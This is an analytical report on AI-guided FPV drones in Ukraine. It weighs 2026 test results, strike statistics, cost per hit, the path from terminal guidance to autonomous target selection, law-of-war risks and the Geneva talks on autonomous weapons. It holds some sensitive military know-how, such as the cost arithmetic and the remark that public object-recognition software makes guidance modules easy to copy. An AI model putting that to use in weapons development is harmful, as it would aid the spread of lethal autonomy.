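In September 2026, LB.ua (2026) reported the first large test of guidance systems under a single scenario. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The drones were multirotors larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each of the seven companies had up to three attempts and needed at least two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry and Brave1 recommended their systems for purchase.

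The ministry didn't publish the number of hits, but the rules limit its possible range. If all 21 attempts were flown, the six successful companies scored 12 to 18 hits in total and the seventh scored at most one, which puts the overall hit rate between 57 and 90 percent.

The number of passes is a little more informative. If every system had a true hit rate of 50 percent on this course, six or more of the seven would pass only about 6 percent of the time. At a hit rate of 70 percent, that would happen slightly more than half the time, and at 80 percent, about 84 percent of the time. These figures assume that the systems are equally good and that each attempt is independent, which is surely too simple. Still, the trial is decent evidence that the better systems can hit a moving vehicle well over half the time on a test range. That is a clear advance on 2025, when guided drones reportedly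 could not hit moving trucks.

The ministry's test is much weaker evidence about combat. The flight was only 2 kilometres, while operators on Jajcay's team were often up to 10 kilometres from the drone. The ministry's description doesn't mention jamming or a comparison group of skilled pilots flying by hand, who might have passed too.

A separate trial did include jamming. Eight manufacturers flew a new type of FPV drone at ranges of up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of electronic warfare. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that some completed the full cycle of tests. This shows that some current drones can operate through jamming at long range, but it is unclear how often they hit their targets or how much of their success came from AI guidance.

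The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and the trials, but it gives no starting number. Using ten times as many guided drones with the same hit rate would produce the same increase, so the figure is evidence that guidance has spread, but not that it has become more accurate. The ministry's 70 percent figure for Avengers Labs, its platform for training AI models, is the share of enemy equipment that the software detects in video and doesn't measure how often drones hit.

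### Why a million verified strikes don't settle the matter

Ukraine publishes detailed totals of verified strikes, which are hits that the Ministry of Defence has confirmed from drone video. Military Times reports 819,737 for 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) gives about 105,800 for January 2026, about 200,200 for June, and more than a million for the year by mid-July. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of sorties, which the ministry does not publish alongside these totals.

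Substitute denominators give nonsensical success rates. Dividing the 2025 strike total by consumption of 200,000 drones a month gives 34 percent. Dividing it by the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukrainian companies were producing per year by 2025, also an Australian Army Research Centre figure, gives 18 percent. Dividing the June 2026 strikes by the 2025 monthly consumption gives 100 percent.

Both the strike counts and the drone counts in these fractions are wrong. The strike counts include hits by bombers that can attack many times, and the 2025 total includes about 32,000 strikes on other drones. Several verified strikes may also have hit the same vehicle, and hits that no camera recorded are missing. The drone counts cover a year's production, but some of those drones sit in storage, never take off, or fly reconnaissance.

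The doubling between January and June doesn't show better accuracy either. Ukraine may have flown twice as many sorties, or crews may have become more careful about submitting video to earn their points. In January 2026 officials said drones accounted for more than 80 percent of targets destroyed, and *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent by September. Drones' share would rise if artillery fired less, even if drones missed more often.

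Some units probably have the data to settle the question. Brovdi's regiment was already tracking results by crew, and Khartia's commander says his brigade collects "a lot of statistics and data". A useful publication would list launches, lock-ons and detonations for guided and unguided drones in the same sector and month, including flights on which the pilot never found a target to lock on to.

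## What the figures imply for autonomous weapons

The reported jump in hit rates also supports a prediction that armies will hand over more of the attack to software as they see it work, until the software chooses the target too. Jamming has made the radio link the weak point of an FPV drone, and guidance software lets drones make hits that jamming would otherwise prevent.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by West Point's law-of-war center, the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey argues that a human can approve every attack only with a working link to the weapon, time to decide and attention to spare. He says the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

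### From steering to choosing

The early part of the argument holds up fairly well. Jajcay's team lost about 37 percent of its sorties to jamming and interference, and the 2026 trials suggest that good software can finish an approach by itself. The argument is much weaker when it moves from steering to choosing targets, because terminal guidance helps only after the pilot has marked something. Operators who complained about jamming along the route were losing video before they had found a target, and only software that searches for targets itself would get around that.

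The incentive to let software choose targets is greater if guidance works less well than its makers say. If guided drones already hit 80 percent of the time, software that also picked the target could add at most 20 percentage points, compared with 50 if they hit half the time. A high hit rate might make commanders trust the software more, but it reflects how well the software steers and isn't evidence that it would choose targets well.

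A shortage of soldiers is probably a stronger motive for autonomy than better accuracy. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one, and Azhnyuk told the paper that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". Raising a 20 percent hit rate to 100 percent would give only five times as many hits, so the remaining factor of 20 would have to come from each soldier launching more drones. One Ukrainian product, Sine Engineering's Pasika, already lets a single operator manage dozens of drones, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report on the Bumblebee.

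### What a hit costs

Buyers would have an incentive to add guidance even if it raised hit rates less than fourfold. The table is a simple calculation, not a manufacturer's estimate. It assumes a $500 drone and a $100 guidance module, the top of the price range CSIS gives, and divides the price by the hit rate to get the cost per hit.

| Drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance, $500 | 15 percent | about $3,300 |
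| Without guidance, $500 | 43 percent | about $1,160 |
| With guidance, $600 | 50 percent | $1,200 |
| With guidance, $600 | 75 percent | $800 |

By CSIS's figures, guidance cuts the cost per hit by about three quarters. If ordinary drones hit 43 percent of the time, as Jajcay recorded for his team, the saving is less than a third. A guided drone that hits only half the time costs slightly more per hit than his team's ordinary drones.

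The module raises the price of a drone by a fifth, so a crew that hits 15 percent of the time recovers the cost once its rate reaches 18 percent. Few crews would notice that rise, and detecting it reliably by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 2,400 sorties with the module and as many without. An army could therefore reasonably buy guidance long before anyone had measured its benefit, especially since making fewer attempts also gives the enemy less time to find the crew.

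The module also makes it easier to build autonomous weapons, because once a drone has a camera and a computer that can recognise objects, its maker may be able to add target selection with a software update. Gerald Mako makes this point in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) and warns that such updates could spread across units faster than military rules can adapt. This seems to be the strongest link between terminal guidance and autonomous weapons, and it doesn't depend on the true hit rate.

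### Who else could use guided drones

CSIS reports that armies use one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine ordinary ones. At the prices above, that would cut the cost per target from $4,000–4,500 to $600–1,200. Both sums are small for an army, and many armed groups could afford either. Skill is the greater barrier, so CSIS's claim that training now takes between 30 minutes and a day may matter more for the spread of these weapons than the hit rate.

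According to the same report, the training that takes less than a day covers only the autonomous functions. The makers of the ZIR module say operators can learn the principles of targeting in a day, but someone still has to fly an FPV drone by hand for several kilometres before the software takes over. Azhnyuk expects that to change. In *The Fourth Law* (Ukraine's Arms Monitor), he compares a fully autonomous drone to a grenade that any soldier with basic skills could use.

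Ukrainian companies try to stop others from copying their products. They encrypt the software, and VGI-9's targeting works only after the pilot enters a PIN. Encryption may protect a particular module for a while, but much of the underlying technology is public, including the free object-recognition program YOLOv8, so a competent team elsewhere could build its own module.

### Where the pilot's control ends

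US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone with terminal guidance can engage a target by itself, but the pilot usually selects the target, so most of today's guided FPV drones fall outside the definition. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, designers of both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any attack.

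When the link fails, the pilot loses the chance to reconsider. The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10, flies at up to 80 km/h and can cover its last 500 to 1,000 metres without communication, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. At full speed that takes 22 to 45 seconds. In that time a targeted truck can pull up beside a civilian car, or a soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands. A pilot who has lost the picture wouldn't see the change and couldn't steer away.

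Armies accepted this limitation long ago. A soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile onto a vehicle, launches it and takes cover, and cannot call it back. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes using automatic target recognition to guide weapons as "anything but new". Seen this way, a guided FPV drone is a slow and very cheap fire-and-forget missile. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that the current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

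The missile comparison works for software that follows a target the pilot marked, but it fits less well when the software finds targets itself. In 2025, CSIS described the ZIR module as detecting vehicles and infantry automatically, locking on from 1 kilometre away and operating autonomously up to 3 kilometres away. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now lists detecting enemy equipment and personnel among the normal uses of AI on drones. A person still selects the target as long as a pilot has to approve what the software finds. If the manufacturer removes that step, the same drone becomes an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Newser reports that some developers acknowledge their systems can already attack soldiers without human input.

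The Fourth Law plans to go that way. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* reports that Azhnyuk regards last-mile targeting as the first of five steps towards drones that need no pilot. The stages are:

1. Terminal guidance, which the company already mass-produces.
2. Autonomous bombing, in which the operator designates a target and the software works out when to release the munition. The company launched a module for this in 2025.
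3. "Autonomous Search and Destroy", in which neural networks identify and track targets.
4. Navigation without GPS.
5. Automatic take-off and landing.

The operator chooses the target in the first two stages. In the third, the company hopes a pilot will only need to launch the drone and assign a point on the map. The software would presumably then have to decide what to attack there.

The plan is better evidence of the company's intentions than of its timetable. According to the headline of that July 2025 article, the drones could work on their own by the end of the year. The company later told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years, and that autonomy might handle certain standardised missions within five to ten years. The ministry could meet its aim of putting AI on every frontline drone with terminal guidance alone, which would not make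 the drones autonomous weapons but would give each one much of the hardware they need to become so.

One account suggests that Ukraine has already tried the final step, attacks by drones with no link to a pilot. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that ten such drones had searched for and attacked targets near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy said that operators who later flew other drones over the area found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Even if he is right, a single test of ten drones does not show that such attacks are routine.

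### Hitting the wrong target

In his account, nobody could watch the drones choose targets because there was no video, and the operators had to work out afterwards what they had hit. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. A hit rate cannot show whether an attack met these requirements, because it measures only how often a drone reaches whatever the pilot or the software selected, even if that is an ambulance.

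Better guidance can even increase the number of unlawful strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the targets crews mark are civilian. A thousand sorties would then hit 4 civilian targets at a 20 percent hit rate and 16 at 80 percent. The share of hits on civilian targets stays the same, so an army that flew fewer sorties to get the same number of hits would do no extra harm. Accurate drones should also cause less damage to bystanders when the target is lawful, but mistakes in choosing targets have to be measured separately.

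Bondar doubted in 2025 that software could tell soldiers from civilians, or one army from the other. She told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, about a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She said the military kept humans involved more for safety than for ethical reasons, because the number of false positives was still far too high. If so, the military could reduce human involvement as the software improves.

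There is little sign that anyone has since solved the problem. The ministry now has more and better data, including 5 million labelled battlefield frames that cover infantry as well as vehicles. But it gives no false alarm rate to go with Avengers Labs' 70 percent detection rate, and a program could find 70 percent of enemy trucks and still mark many civilian ones as enemy. The ministry also doesn't say how often its software confuses soldiers with civilians, the error that matters most for an autonomous weapon. Recognising a uniform would not be enough, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

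### Keeping the pilot on a cable

Fibre-optic control is a serious objection to the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary, because it lets the pilot turn the drone away at the last moment. Fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those the National Guard was using in September 2026, so much of Ukraine's response to jamming has kept people in control.

Carey accepts that fibre is an exception, but says a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all". That seems too strong when most of one service's drones meet the condition. His argument is stronger for missions that fibre can't reach, and War Room (2025) reported that countermeasures to fibre were already in development. Rising fibre prices could also push units back towards radio and guidance. Fibre also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, since each drone still needs one.

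### Ukraine's policy and the Geneva talks

The Ministry of Defence says a human operator makes the final choice of target and decides whether to engage it. In AP's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI*, Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, said the goal was "not about reaching 100% autonomy" but about being efficient on the battlefield. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also reported that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Both statements may be true if the rules are internal instructions, but then outsiders can't easily check what they require. If "final stages" includes the last seconds of flight, people cannot verify the target as the rules require once a drone has lost its link.

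Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet recommended for Ukraine's forces but not legally binding, gives more specific guidelines. It calls for meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. Crews should call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, and an autonomous system that loses its link should return, shut down or neutralise itself. Terminal guidance, by contrast, is designed to continue the attack after the link is lost. The rule on lost links may not apply to a drone whose pilot chose the target, because the booklet defines autonomous systems as ones that select targets themselves. But the duty to call off an unlawful attack applies to all drones, and a pilot can't do that without a link.

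The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that human operators may also "rubber-stamp" recommendations that arrive too fast to check. Carey would instead have commanders decide in advance where and when each certified system may attack by itself. These limits would be loaded before launch so that they work under jamming. An investigator could then ask who had approved an area and why. But the map of approved areas would have to stay accurate as civilians and troops moved, which Carey concedes is "the real work".

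International rules are still some way off. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether any rules will be binding. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block the result.
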